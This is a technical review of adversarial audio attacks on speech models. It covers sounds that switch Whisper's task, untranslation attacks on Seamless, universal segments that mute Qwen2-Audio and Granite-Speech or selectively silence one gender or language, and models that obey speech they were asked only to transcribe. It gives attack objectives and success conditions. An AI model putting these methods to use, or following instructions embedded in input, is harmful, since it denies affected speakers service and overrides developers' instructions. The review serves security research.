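Here *s* is the average probability of English. For the weak French attack, the expected word error rate is 0.429 × 55.3 + 0.571 × 115, or 89.4%, and the measured rate was 91.5%. The calculation is approximate because word error rate gives long sentences more weight and BLEU pools its counts over the whole test set. Each cell below gives the measured score, then the expected one.

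| Speech and attack | Word error rate (%) | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, weak | 91.5 / 89.4 | 8.6 / 7.7 | 16.5 / 30.4 |
| French, middle | 79.4 / 77.7 | 11.0 / 11.0 | 32.9 / 37.4 |
| French, strong | 57.6 / 56.4 | 17.5 / 17.1 | 47.4 / 50.4 |
| German, strong | 78.6 / 55.8 | 13.0 / 18.1 | 23.8 / 43.1 |
| Russian, strong | 96.8 / 63.4 | 10.4 / 13.9 | 16.8 / 38.7 |
| Korean, strong | 93.6 / 73.3 | 8.5 / 9.5 | 18.4 / 34.2 |

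For French, the word error rates and BLEU scores are close to what a clean switch would produce, but the COMET score for the weak attack is 16.5 when it should be about 30. That is barely above the score for ordinary French transcripts. One possible reason is that the segment damaged the French transcripts that did not switch. Such damage would hardly affect word error rate or BLEU, because both are measured against English references. Comparing those transcripts with French references would show whether they were damaged, but Raina and Gales report only comparisons with English. Their claim that Whisper transcribes normally when the attack fails is therefore less well supported than their claim about the language of the output.

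For the other three languages, the measured word error rates were 20 to 33 points higher than expected from a clean switch to translation. The sound reliably made Whisper write English, and much of it translated the speech, but the text differed from what translation mode would have produced.

Even for French, about one word in five differed from the normal translation. Some of that difference could come from having an unfamiliar noise before the speech. A useful control would be to play the same segment, or a random one of equal loudness, with Whisper set to translate. The muting experiment included random segments, but Raina and Gales give no such comparison for task control.

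### The task token or the language token?

Whisper can also translate in transcription mode, which gives the attack another possible way to produce English. *Prompting the Hidden Talent of Web-Scale Speech Models for Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2023) tested token combinations that were absent from Whisper's training. With the translation token, the model wrote only English, regardless of the language token. When given English speech and the transcription token, it could write in another language if the language token specified that language.

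*Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning for Speech Translation* (2024) found the same for Chinese. Given English speech and a Chinese language token, Whisper scored 1.0 BLEU with the translation token and 10.3 with the transcription token. Whisper could therefore translate into Chinese without being trained to, but only weakly, since further training for this task raised the score to 29.1.

The segments made by Raina and Gales might therefore act like a translation token, or like an English language token while Whisper is still set to transcribe. Their objective rewards English text regardless of how Whisper produces it. They could have tested the two explanations by running Whisper on French speech without an attack, using the transcription token and an English language token, and checking whether the attacked text was more like that output or like an ordinary translation. They studied only the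 text and not the model's internal activity, so the mechanism remains unresolved.

Either route is possible because the encoder's final output contains what the decoder needs for both transcription and translation. An added sound therefore only has to influence which task the decoder performs. *DecoderLens* (2023) fed the output of Whisper medium's earlier encoder layers straight into the decoder, and found that the information needed for transcription appeared in earlier layers than that needed for translation.

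An attacker can also target the language token directly whenever Whisper has to predict it from the audio. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, added faint noise to recordings to make Whisper medium detect the wrong language. The speech had about 30,000 times as much energy as the noise. They tested 100 sentences in each of seven languages and tried to make Whisper detect English, Tagalog or Serbian.

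The attack raised the word error rate more when Whisper had less training data in the true language. The rate rose above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which had little training data, and could reach 75% or more for Czech, Danish and Indonesian. The increase was smaller for well-represented languages such as Italian, but still at least 16 percentage points, except when the attack's target language was the true one. A single universal noise, made using only 70 sentences and lasting the full 30 seconds of Whisper's window, raised the rate by 20 to 40 points in every language.

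Unlike the clean French switches, those involving languages with little training data produced output that Olivier and Raj describe as mostly nonsense that mixed the true and false languages. An attacker who changes a control token through sound therefore does not always get a working alternative task.

Setting the language manually avoids this attack on detection, since Whisper no longer has to detect the language. It would probably not stop a sound from switching the task. Raina and Gales describe a prompt whose language token matches the language of the speech, so their audio segments appear to have overridden a French token as well as a transcription token.

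### Limits of the experiment

A listener would easily notice the strong segment, which lasts five seconds and can reach full volume. Samples in digital audio normally lie between −1 and 1, but the segment's amplitude limit was 2.0, twice what an ordinary audio file can hold, so the limit barely constrained it. Software that saved or played the segment might cut off the peaks, and Raina and Gales do not say whether the segment would still work without them.

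The sound's length is also uncertain. The version of Raina and Gales's paper with the published title gives 5.12 seconds. Another version, with a slightly different title, gives 2.56 seconds but reports exactly the same French scores.

These strong segments produced the near-total success in all four languages. With the short segments, Whisper switched to translation for 43% of French recordings when the sound was quiet and 62% when it was louder. Raina and Gales did not test the short segments on the other languages.

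They also inserted the sound digitally, so the results do not show whether a loudspeaker and microphone would preserve it. Each segment was universal only in that it worked on new recordings in the language it was made for. They did not test a French segment on German speech, or any segment on a different model. Segments made to mute one version of Whisper did nothing to the others, so these segments may not transfer between models either.

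The experiment tested only Whisper medium. The large versions translate better, which gives an attacker a stronger ability to exploit, but they may also be harder to control. The popular turbo version is a poor target for this attack because it no longer translates properly even when set to do so.

### Making a translator repeat the original language

The opposite attack stops a translation system from translating. *When Translators Refuse to Translate* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, USENIX Security, August 2025) calls this an untranslation attack and uses it against two of Meta's Seamless models. The larger, Seamless M4T v2, has 2.3 billion weights and handles about 100 languages.

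In these models, unlike in Whisper, the token for the output language also determines the task. The model translates if that language differs from the language of the speech, and transcribes if the two are the same. An attacker who weakens this token's effect can therefore change both the output language and the task.

Wu and colleagues first looked at the scores that the M4T model gives to its possible first words. When it translated English into French, the correct French token scored 15.1 on average, the English one 7.4, and the vocabulary as a whole 1.1. At those scores, the French token is about 2,200 times as likely as the English one, so the model works properly in ordinary use. But the French token is more than a million times as likely as an average token. The original English word's score is thus much closer to the French token's than most alternatives are, and a smaller change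 in the sound can put it first.

The attack has the same two steps as the one on Whisper. Wu and colleagues recorded what the model would produce as a speech recogniser, then adjusted the sound so that it produced the same thing when set to translate. But they saved the probabilities of all the possible tokens at each position, and not just the winning text:

$$L_s=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{KL}(P_t\parallel Q_t)$$

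*Q*ₜ is the set of probabilities at position *t* in recognition mode, and *P*ₜ is the set in translation mode with the altered sound. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and increases as they become more different. The attacker minimizes the sum over the first *T* tokens, normally five.

A second term weakens the language token directly:

$$L_d=-\sum_{t}\sum_{h}\log(1-w_{h,t})$$

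Here *w* is the attention the decoder gives to the language token at position *t*, in each parallel attention calculation *h*. Reducing this sum makes the decoder rely less on the token. Average success was 93.5% with the two new terms, compared with 90.8% for a more conventional objective. The gain is modest, so simpler methods could already exploit most of the weakness.

For the main test, Wu and colleagues made a separate faint noise for each recording and set the models to translate English into German. They counted an attack as successful only if the whole output stayed in English. Across six sets of recordings, the average success rate was 93.3% on M4T v2 and 95.8% on Seamless Expressive. On TED talks, the models' BLEU scores fell from 24.2 to 5.1 and from 39.2 to 5.4, respectively. Thirty listeners gave the altered recordings an average quality score of 3.18 out of 5, compared with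 3.62 for the originals, so the noise was noticeable on average but mild.

They also compared the untranslation attack with an older attack that tries to change the meaning of a translation. For French speech translated into English, the untranslation attack succeeded on 85% of recordings and the older attack on 28%. The comparison favours the untranslation attack, because the older one stopped as soon as the first token changed. Even so, it suggests that changing the output language can be easier than changing what a sentence means.

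### Why the first words matter so much

The Seamless results support the explanation for Whisper's all-or-nothing behaviour. When Wu and colleagues targeted only the first token, the average success rate was still 88.5%. In one example, they targeted the words "With great power", and the model left the rest of the English sentence untranslated as well.

The failures are consistent with this. In a sentence that began with "Tom and Jerry", the model produced the opening as intended but then continued in French. Names often stay the same in translation, so they give little indication of which language should follow, and the language token could still take effect after them.

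Whisper and Seamless are different models, so this evidence is indirect. An easy check on Whisper would be to sort the recordings where it failed to switch tasks by their first few words.

### One sound for many speakers

Wu and colleagues also made a universal version. Every attempt to mix one fixed noise into different recordings failed, so they put a one-second segment after the speech. A sound at the end can still change the first word of the output because the encoder processes the whole recording before the decoder starts producing text.

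A segment made from four combined datasets succeeded on 79.2% of test recordings on average. Half-second segments had a success rate of only 17%, and segments longer than one second did little better than one-second segments.

The choice of training recordings mattered much more than it did for muting. A segment made from TED talks worked on 79.4% of other talks but on no more than 12.8% of recordings from the other three datasets. Segments made from Common Voice, where volunteers record themselves on their own equipment, worked at least 70% of the time on every dataset. An attacker who does not know what the victim's audio will be like would need varied training recordings.

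Wu and colleagues also tested the sound in a meeting room, playing it from a phone one metre from the speaker. It never worked at 50 decibels, but it worked 10% of the time at 60, about as loud as the speech, and 40% of the time at 70. They had not designed the sound for loudspeakers, so a determined attacker might do better. But the attacker would have to play it just after the person stopped talking and before the recording ended.

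The likely harm is disruption. On a video site, viewers might get subtitles in a language they cannot read. In a conversation, one person would hear or see the other's words repeated without translation. People would notice the failure quickly, though they might blame the translation service rather than the sound.

### Has anyone repeated the result on newer models?

No published study appears to have repeated the switch from transcription to translation on NVIDIA's Canary, which also selects its task with a tag. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) attacked Canary in a different way in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*. They used both altered speech and specially generated music to make it output insulting sentences of their choice.

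When the music was made to work in all four of Canary's languages, all ten trials in each language succeeded, so sound can control what Canary writes. But Canary was still translating, and the attackers had replaced the content without changing the task. Forcing one chosen sentence is also easier than making a model correctly translate whatever the speaker says.

The closest follow-up, *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2025), applies a similar objective to the speech language model Qwen2-Audio. Raina and Gales are among its five authors, so it extends their result to another kind of model but does not independently confirm it. In June 2026, Xie and colleagues mentioned the Whisper result in a survey of earlier attacks but did not test it.

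The untranslation attack gives some independent support, since a different team used sound alone to change the task of a different family of models. But it did not test the switch from transcription to translation, so the evidence that sound can make Whisper translate instead of transcribe still comes from one experiment on one model.

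## Do speech models built on language models resist these attacks?

Speech language models resist the shortest sounds that worked on Whisper, but not longer ones. In a paper published in *Findings of EMNLP* in November 2025, Ma and colleagues at Cambridge built universal segments for two of these models, Qwen2-Audio and IBM's Granite-Speech. A 0.64-second segment failed to mute either model. A 3.2-second segment made Qwen2-Audio return only empty transcripts in the main test, and another 3.2-second segment made it write English transcripts when the text prompt asked for a French translation. It is less clear whether the second of these changed the model's task or only its output language.

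### Two models with different designs

Qwen2-Audio connects the encoder of Whisper large-v3 to a language model with about seven billion weights. The encoder produces 50 vectors per second of sound, and a pooling layer merges them in pairs, so the language model receives 25 vectors per second. Ma and colleagues attacked the version trained to follow instructions.

Granite-Speech has the narrower purpose of transcribing English and translating it into other languages. Its adapter compresses the sound further, to 10 positions per second. A text prompt in ordinary words still selects the task. In *Granite-speech*, Saon, Dekel and colleagues (2025) describe training the next version of the model on 24 wordings of the request to transcribe.

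IBM presents the design as a safety feature in the model card for *Granite-speech-3.2-8b* (2025), the version that the Cambridge team attacked. The speech model only writes text, and a developer who wants an answer to that text must make a second call to the underlying language model. IBM says this "minimizes the risk of adversarial inputs" compared with models that interpret audio directly.

Saon and colleagues tested the next version's safety by pairing harmful written instructions with quiet noise, and then with ordinary speech. The model repeated the instructions without carrying them out, and it transcribed the speech correctly. But they had not optimised the noise or the speech to change the model's output, so these tests are weak evidence about how it handles adversarial audio.

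### A longer sound mutes both models

Ma and colleagues used one form of objective for all their attacks:

$$\hat{\tilde{\mathbf{x}}}=\arg\max_{\tilde{\mathbf{x}}}\;P(\mathbf{y}_{\text{target}}\mid\text{Enc}(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}\oplus\mathbf{x}),\mathcal{P})$$

**x̃** and **x** are again the segment and the speech, Enc is the encoder, and 𝒫 is the text prompt. The attacker changes only **x̃**. For muting, the target **y** is the end token in the first position, as for Whisper.

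The team made the segments with one set of LibriSpeech audiobook recordings and tested them on another. The table gives the percentage of recordings muted, counting outputs that contained only blank characters. Beam search is a more thorough alternative to greedy decoding.

| Segment length | Qwen2-Audio, greedy | Qwen2-Audio, beam search | Granite-Speech, greedy | Granite-Speech, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
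| 0.64 seconds | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1.6 seconds | 95.5 | 95.8 | 74.0 | 17.3 |
| 3.2 seconds | 100.0 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 46.0 |
| 6.4 seconds | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 81.1 |

The shortest segment raised word error rates without muting any speech. Under greedy decoding, Qwen2-Audio's rate rose from 6.6% to 22.1%, and Granite-Speech's from 3.5% to 5.3%.

Ma and colleagues attribute the need for longer segments to model size, since both models are about nine times larger than Whisper medium. Both models also compress audio into fewer positions, which could contribute. A 0.64-second segment fills 32 encoder positions in Whisper, but only 16 positions in Qwen2-Audio's language model and about 6 in Granite-Speech's. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because the models differ from Whisper in both size and compression.

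Granite-Speech's encoder also processes sound in four-second blocks. A 3.2-second segment shares its block with less than a second of speech, so it can have little direct effect on how the encoder represents the rest of the speech. The muting therefore probably depends on the language model, which processes the segment, the speech and the text prompt together.

### Why beam search prevented some of the muting

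To mute a model that uses greedy decoding, an attacker only has to make the end token the most likely first token, even by a small margin. Decoding then stops without exploring other outputs.

Beam search keeps several candidate texts at once, five in this experiment, and compares their overall scores. An empty text can lead after the first step and still lose to a full sentence later. The usual score adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities and divides by a power of the text's length:

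$$\text{score}(\mathbf{y})=\frac{1}{L^{\alpha}}\sum_{m=1}^{L}\log P(y_m\mid y_{<m},\mathbf{x},\mathcal{P})$$

*L* is the number of tokens, and α is a setting called the length penalty. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives the default α as 1.0, which makes the score an average per token. Log probabilities are negative, so dividing by a larger length brings the score closer to zero. This favours longer texts, despite the setting's name.

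Suppose a segment leads the model to assign a first-step probability of 60% to the end token and 30% to the correct first word. Greedy decoding outputs nothing. Beam search compares the average log probability per token, so the empty text scores log 0.6, or −0.51. If the correct transcript needs 18 more tokens, each with a probability of 95%, its log probabilities total −2.13 over 19 tokens. The average is −0.11, which is higher than −0.51, so beam search chooses the transcript. But if the end token has a probability of 99% and the correct first word 0.5%, the empty text scores −0.01 and the transcript −0.33, so beam search also outputs nothing.

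An attacker therefore needs a more decisive segment to defeat beam search. The segments for Qwen2-Audio were apparently decisive enough, because they worked equally well with both decoding methods, but many of those for Granite-Speech were not. Ma and colleagues also attribute the attack's lower success on Granite-Speech to the length penalty.

Dividing by length provides the protection, so beam search without that step could make muting easier. In the example, the undivided totals are −0.51 for the empty text and −2.13 for the transcript, so the empty text would score higher. Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, explain that a longer output tends to score lower because more probabilities are multiplied together. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found that without dividing by length, an English-to-German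 translation model gave its highest score to the empty translation for 51.8% of sentences, with no attacker involved.

Recordings that escaped muting were not always transcribed well. With the 3.2-second segment and beam search, 46% of Granite-Speech's transcripts were empty, yet the average length across all transcripts was 16.2 words, close to the normal 17.8. The non-empty transcripts must therefore have averaged about 30 words. One possible reason is that longer recordings resisted muting better, as they did on Whisper, but Granite-Speech also invented text and repeated phrases. The overall word error rate was 58.4%, compared with 3.3% without the attack.

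IBM's sample code for the attacked version uses beam search with four candidates and a length penalty of 1.0. The sample code for newer versions, in IBM's *granite speech 3.3 8b* and, for version 4.1, *Granite Speech*, keeps only one candidate, which amounts to greedy decoding. Developers who copy this code will use greedy decoding, and the older model was easier to mute with that method. The Cambridge team did not attack the newer versions, so their resistance is unknown.

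### The same segment under other prompts

An attacker usually cannot see an application's text prompt, so it matters whether a segment made for one prompt works under another. The team tested the 3.2-second segment made for Qwen2-Audio with the transcription prompt under prompts to translate into French and to identify the speaker's gender. They also changed the recordings. The table shows the percentage muted under beam search.

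| Recordings | Transcribe | Translate into French | Identify gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| English audiobooks | 99.9 | 99.7 | 97.0 |
| English TED talks | 96.7 | 97.0 | 85.2 |
| English BBC broadcasts | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.3 |
| English Common Voice clips | 99.2 | 99.2 | 97.0 |
| French | 92.0 | 92.0 | 94.8 |
| German | 74.0 | 58.7 | 83.3 |
| Japanese | 93.7 | 88.9 | 92.6 |
| Chinese | 98.4 | 99.8 | 77.9 |

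Only the prompt differs between rows, so the table isolates the prompt's effect, which the corresponding Whisper test could not do. On English speech, asking for a translation made almost no difference. The gender prompt lowered success more, particularly on TED talks, where muting succeeded 85.2% of the time. This contradicts the team's summary that muting success stayed above 97% on English recordings under the other prompts.

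Changing the language had a larger and less consistent effect. German was hardest to mute with the prompts to transcribe and translate, but Chinese was hardest with the gender prompt. Even so, the segment transferred much better than the one for Whisper medium, which muted at most about half of the recordings when both the language and the task changed. A hidden prompt therefore gives a developer little protection against muting.

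### From translation back to transcription

To test task control, Ma and colleagues gave Qwen2-Audio the prompt "Translate the speech into French" and looked for a sound that would make the model transcribe English speech instead. This reverses the Whisper experiment, in which sound turned transcription into translation.

The researchers made two segments with different targets. For one, the targets were the transcripts Qwen2-Audio wrote when prompted to transcribe, just as the Whisper experiment used that model's own outputs. For the other, the targets were transcripts written by people.

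The next table compares the outputs with the correct English transcripts. The last three columns give LangDetect's average probability for each language.

| Text prompt | Segment made with | Word error rate (%) | English (%) | French (%) | Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe | No segment | 5.2 | 96.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Translate into French | No segment | 89.2 | 17.5 | 80.8 | 0.2 |
| Translate into French | Model's transcripts | 6.3 | 96.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
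| Translate into French | Human transcripts | 7.2 | 96.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Translate into Chinese | No segment | 66.4 | 32.0 | 0.1 | 63.0 |
| Translate into Chinese | Model's transcripts | 6.4 | 96.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Translate into Chinese | Human transcripts | 7.1 | 96.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

With either segment, the output was an English transcript instead of a French translation, and it was nearly as accurate as a normal transcript. An English probability of 96% is about as high as can be expected, since ordinary transcripts scored 96.8%. The segments worked equally well with the prompt to translate into Chinese, which the team had not used when making them.

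Qwen2-Audio was probably easy to push toward transcription. Without any attack, it already produced a lot of English when the prompt asked for French or Chinese, and judging by the scores, these outputs were probably mostly transcripts. If 32% of the outputs under the Chinese prompt were normal transcripts and the rest had an error rate of 100%, the overall rate would be about 70%, close to the measured 66.4%. The sound may therefore have strengthened an existing tendency. A stronger test would be to try to make Qwen2-Audio translate when the prompt asks for a transcript, or do something unrelated to the prompt.

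### Did the sound change the task or the language?

The accurate transcripts don't show whether the sound made the model ignore the whole instruction or only the word "French". A model that still obeyed "translate" could have produced the same output, because translating English speech into English gives a transcript.

Changing the language of a gender-detection answer does not turn it into a transcript. The team kept the same two segments and asked Qwen2-Audio to identify the speaker's gender, either without specifying a reply language or requesting French or Chinese. Each cell below gives the accuracy, then the average probability that the reply was in English.

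| Requested reply | No segment (%) | Segment from the model's transcripts (%) | Segment from human transcripts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No language named | 92.7 / 100.0 | 90.7 / 100.0 | 60.8 / 99.4 |
| French | 91.7 / 17.8 | 91.5 / 95.3 | 55.6 / 95.9 |
| Chinese | 92.7 / 12.9 | 89.7 / 57.6 | 66.6 / 62.0 |

With the segment made from its own transcripts, Qwen2-Audio still identified gender about as well as before, but it usually answered in English when the prompt asked for French, so the segment overrode the requested language but not the task. The same effect probably explains at least part of the translation results, which are therefore better evidence that the attack can control the output language than that it can control the task.

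For many recordings, the segment made from human transcripts caused Qwen2-Audio to transcribe the speech instead of naming a gender. The accuracy figures suggest that this happened for roughly 28% to 39% of the recordings, depending on the prompt, assuming that every transcript counts as a wrong answer and the remaining answers are as accurate as usual. The attack was far less reliable here than in the translation test, where the switch was nearly total.

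Ma and colleagues suggest that the cleaner human transcripts made the segment overfit to transcription. Another possibility is that human transcripts differ in style from the model's own. A sound that only changed the output language would then not reproduce the target text closely, so the search would favour sounds that push the model more strongly to transcribe. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

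Even language control depended on the prompt. Both segments removed nearly all the Chinese from replies to the Chinese translation prompt, but about 42% of replies to the gender prompt stayed in Chinese with one segment and 35% with the other. Replies to the gender prompt can be very short, which also makes automatic language detection less reliable.

The Whisper experiment similarly leaves it unclear whether the attack overrides the task token or the language token. To test task control in speech language models, researchers need a second task whose correct output differs from what a change of language alone would produce.

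### Muting only some speakers

A universal segment normally has the same effect on every recording. Ma and colleagues also made selective attacks, in which one fixed sound mutes some speakers and leaves others alone. They did this by changing the target text:

$$\mathbf{y}_{\text{target}}=\begin{cases}\text{end token}, & f(\mathbf{x})=1\\ \text{the model's normal transcript}, & f(\mathbf{x})=0\end{cases}$$

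The function *f* equals 1 for recordings that the attacker wants to mute, such as those of women. The attacker needs these labels only while making the segment. During the attack, whether a recording is muted has to depend on how the model itself processes the voice.

Qwen2-Audio can do this because it already represents such traits. It identified speakers' gender with 92.7% accuracy without special training. The next table shows how two selective segments affected its transcripts.

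| Segment | Speakers | Average words written | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Men | 16.5 | 5.9 |
| None | Women | 19.1 | 4.5 |
| Mute women | Men | 14.4 | 19.4 |
| Mute women | Women | 2.2 | 89.2 |
| Mute men | Men | 4.8 | 73.2 |
| Mute men | Women | 18.9 | 6.6 |

The first segment muted 92.2% of the women's recordings, but also 14.7% of the men's. The second muted only 71.2% of the men's recordings, but it did little harm to the women's transcripts.

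The mistakes were related to how the model classified each voice, which need not match the speaker's gender. With the segment aimed at women, recordings that Qwen2-Audio rated as more likely male tended to keep longer transcripts. A man whose voice the model associates with women would therefore be more likely to lose his transcript.

The team then made segments for pairs of languages, muting one and keeping the other. Error rates for Chinese count characters instead of words.

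| Language to mute | Language to keep | Muted, first language (%) | Muted, second language (%) | Error rate for the kept language, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | French | 85.4 | 0.0 | 10.3 → 12.6 |
| French | English | 62.1 | 2.6 | 5.6 → 19.0 |
| English | Chinese | 85.4 | 0.0 | 9.9 → 10.3 |
| Chinese | English | 92.6 | 0.0 | 5.6 → 14.9 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the attack mutes one language without significantly affecting the other. That is fair for the French and Chinese transcripts it was supposed to preserve, but the English error rate roughly tripled when English was the language to keep. With the segment that muted Chinese, most of the English errors were wrong words. With the one that muted French, the model also left out many more English words than usual. Counting only empty transcripts would miss most of these errors.

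The team also argues that English and Chinese are easier to separate than English and French because they differ more. Muting Chinese worked better than muting French, but muting English succeeded at the same rate in both pairs.

### How selective muting could discriminate

An attacker who can edit each file separately can add an ordinary muting segment to only the recordings they want to suppress, so they do not need a selective sound. A selective sound is useful when the same sound will precede many people's speech and the attacker cannot choose who speaks next. For example, an attacker might tamper with the jingle that a telephone service plays at the start of each recording. Callers who speak the targeted language would then get no transcript, and any service that depended on the transcript would not work for them.

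Ma and colleagues warn that such attacks could worsen some groups' access to information and services and may be hard to detect. Averages across all callers could hide the problem. If 2% of a service's callers spoke Chinese and a segment muted 92.6% of them, the share of empty transcripts would rise by less than two percentage points. Staff might also mistake the failures for ordinary bias in the model, because speech recognition often works better for some groups than for others.

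The side effects would make the attack easier to notice. If the results carried over to the same example, the error rate for English speakers would also rise sharply, which could show up in routine checks. The experiments cover only two traits, gender and language, and each language segment had just one language to keep. It is not yet known whether a sound could single out an accent, an age group or one person.

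### How much the attacker must know

Ma and colleagues used white-box access to make every segment. Anyone can get that access to the two models in the study by downloading their weights. The team did not test black-box attacks.

A later attack required less access to the model. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) attacked Qwen2-Audio using gradients from its audio encoder, without using the language model. They created a recording of a target phrase with synthetic speech and saved the vectors that the encoder produced for it. Then they searched for one faint noise that, when mixed into many different recordings, made the encoder produce similar vectors.

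The attack targeted three phrases: a wake phrase, a command to unlock a door and a threat to delete data. On average across three sets of recordings, Qwen2-Audio output the target phrase for between 72.8% and 92.6% of recordings, while random noise never produced it. Keeping the language model secret may therefore not protect a product whose encoder is public.

Ziv and colleagues, however, replaced what the model heard without changing its task. They counted an attack as successful when the transcript matched the phrase, so the result does not show that the model would act on that phrase. They also tested only one speech language model. Qwen2-Audio's encoder started from Whisper's weights, but further training may have changed it, so a noise made on the public Whisper encoder might not work as well on it.

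An attacker without white-box access to a model can also try an attack built on another complete model. Xie and colleagues made a universal segment for wav2vec 2.0, an older speech recognition model, and tried it on HuBERT, a related one. HuBERT's word error rate rose from about 2% to an average of 8.5%. This effect is much weaker than muting, and neither model is a speech language model.

The strongest results come from very few systems. Ma and colleagues muted two models but tested task control and selective muting only on Qwen2-Audio, which dates from 2024. Granite-Speech's narrower training might make it harder to redirect, or its tendency to transcribe might make it easier to switch to transcription.

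## When does a model obey or answer speech it was asked to transcribe?

A speech language model can answer or obey the words in a recording when only a text prompt tells it to transcribe them, even if nobody has optimised the sound to cause this. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash Transcriptions*, a post on Google's developer forum, Quinn_Damerell described using a Gemini model for live transcription. It worked about 95% of the time, but otherwise the model replied to the speaker. When someone asked aloud which model it was, it usually wrote that it was Google Gemini, although the system prompt forbade replies and gave that question as an example of words to transcribe. A Google employee could not reproduce the fault.

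No published study appears to have measured how often current models obey or answer speech they were asked to transcribe. The evidence comes from experiments on related behaviour and from users' reports, which are much weaker evidence.

### Instructions and speech in one sequence

Whisper is unlikely to obey or answer speech it was asked to transcribe, because it was trained only on the two tasks that its task tokens select, transcription and translation. When the speech in a training example was a question, the correct output was always a transcript or translation of that question, never an answer to it.

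A speech language model usually starts from a text model trained to answer questions and follow requests. It receives the text prompt and the speech in a single sequence, so nothing strictly separates the developer's instructions from the speaker's. When OpenAI released transcription models built on GPT-4o, the software developer Simon Willison worried that this could keep spoken words resembling an instruction out of the transcript (Willison 2025, *New audio models from OpenAI*). He also quoted OpenAI's Jeff Harris on the opposite task, reading text aloud. Harris said that an earlier model, told to speak the words "What is the capital of Italy", would often say "Rome" instead.

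A cascade can have the same problem if a language model tidies the transcript. The dictation app Superwhisper has a mode that does this, and a user complained in *Ability to have language model ignore questions* that the language model answered dictated questions despite instructions to only transcribe them.

Some products let speech change the task by design. OpenWhispr's *It answers instead of typing* explains that saying the name of the app's voice agent turns the rest of the dictation into a command. The name acts much like a spoken task token, and anyone near the microphone can say it unless the app checks who is speaking. Attackers can also hide commands. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) describes hiding them under ordinary speech, and Chen and colleagues hid them in optimised sound.

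### Models that cannot simply repeat a text

The clearest measurements come from an experiment that used text instead of speech. In *SpeechMapper*, Mohapatra, Zanon Boito and Calapodescu (2026) built an adapter that converts speech into vectors resembling a language model's text vectors. While looking for a good transcription prompt, they gave Llama 3.1 8B the correct transcripts of audiobook recordings and asked it to repeat them.

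Even with the best prompt, the word error rate was 0.1%. The errors came from nine sentences that Llama corrected or continued, for instance by completing a biblical passage, which pushed each sentence's error rate above 200%. Mishearing cannot explain these errors. With a simpler prompt, the word error rate was 1.4% for Llama and 3.8% to 3.9% for another model, EuroLLM, even though the team had already written the opening of the answer.

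These failures were rare, but audiobook sentences seldom sound like requests to an assistant. A recording full of questions and commands might cause more failures.

The failures were more varied when the input came from real speech. EuroLLM sometimes declined to repeat a sentence because it was too long, or said the context was unclear. It once changed "this was your plan" to "this was my plan", as if the model were the one speaking. The adapter was still early in training, so some of these outputs may reflect garbled input.

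A short round of further training on transcription, which changed only the adapter and not the language model, cut EuroLLM's error rate on clean audiobook speech from 21.5% to 2.9%. But this training also made the models follow the prompt less reliably. When asked to translate, the Llama version answered in the requested language only 56.6% of the time and in English 31.5% of the time. Adding a training objective that kept the adapter's vectors close to real text vectors reduced the English share to 2.3%.

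A model trained only to transcribe keeps transcribing even when the prompt asks for something else. In *DirectSpeech2LLM*, Zimmermann (2026) calls this failure prompt overfitting. It may also explain why, in the Cambridge experiment, Qwen2-Audio often wrote English when the prompt asked for French, even without an attack.

A product that only transcribes can benefit from a model that ignores other requests. The Qwen Team trained its speech recognition model not to follow natural-language instructions in the prompt, partly to reduce "instruction injection" (*Qwen3-ASR Technical Report*, 2026). The model still uses text in the system prompt as background knowledge, which can affect the transcript.

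### How the wording of the prompt affects accuracy

A small change to the prompt can affect accuracy even when the task stays the same. Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Speech Recognition Through Learnable Projection*, compared ten prompts, one of them empty. They connected a fixed speech encoder to a fixed language model, Vicuna-7B, and trained a new adapter for each prompt and dataset. The table gives word error rates for three of their test sets.

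| Prompt | Telephone conversations (%) | Contact-centre calls (%) | Clean audiobook speech (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction to transcribe | 29.26 | 13.00 | 3.09 |
| No written instruction | 27.00 | 12.75 | 2.84 |
| Best prompt for that test set | 25.26 | 11.81 | 2.72 |

No prompt was best on every test set. On these three, the model made fewer errors without an instruction than with the original one, so the adapter must have learned the task during training. In such a system, the written instruction may appear to control the task but have little effect on which task the model performs.

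Each prompt had its own training run, so the experiment did not test what happens when a developer edits the prompt of a finished product. Some of the differences could be chance variation between runs, especially for the telephone conversations, where the test set lasts only 1.5 hours. The study measured transcription accuracy, not whether the model obeyed the speaker.

Burdisso and colleagues then added a small network that adjusts the prompt's vectors before they reach the language model. It lowered the error rate in 44 of 45 comparisons. On the telephone conversations, the gap in error rate between the best and worst of the written prompts shrank from 4.0 to 1.8 percentage points.

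### Prompts that appear in transcripts

Users of OpenAI's GPT-4o transcription models have reported prompt leakage, in which text from the prompt appears in the transcript even though nobody spoke it. The following cases come from forum posts, not controlled tests.

In *Transcription model gpt-4o-mini-transcribe prompt leakage*, a developer found that breathing into the microphone, or a long pause with background noise, often made the model output all or part of the prompt's last sentence. Another user replied that switching from gpt-4o-transcribe to whisper-1 had avoided the problem. In *GPT-4o-Transcribe*, a developer reported transcripts that exactly repeated a Spanish prompt. Both developers had written their prompts, so they could recognise the text.

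A leak of hidden text is harder to verify, because a language model can invent a plausible system prompt. In *Gpt-4o-transcribe returns system prompt*, a user sent a clip of instrumental music and received what looked like OpenAI's instructions. According to the text, context from the user would follow between delimiters, and the model should neither answer it nor include it in the transcript. If the text is genuine, OpenAI was using a written instruction to separate data from commands, and that instruction leaked.

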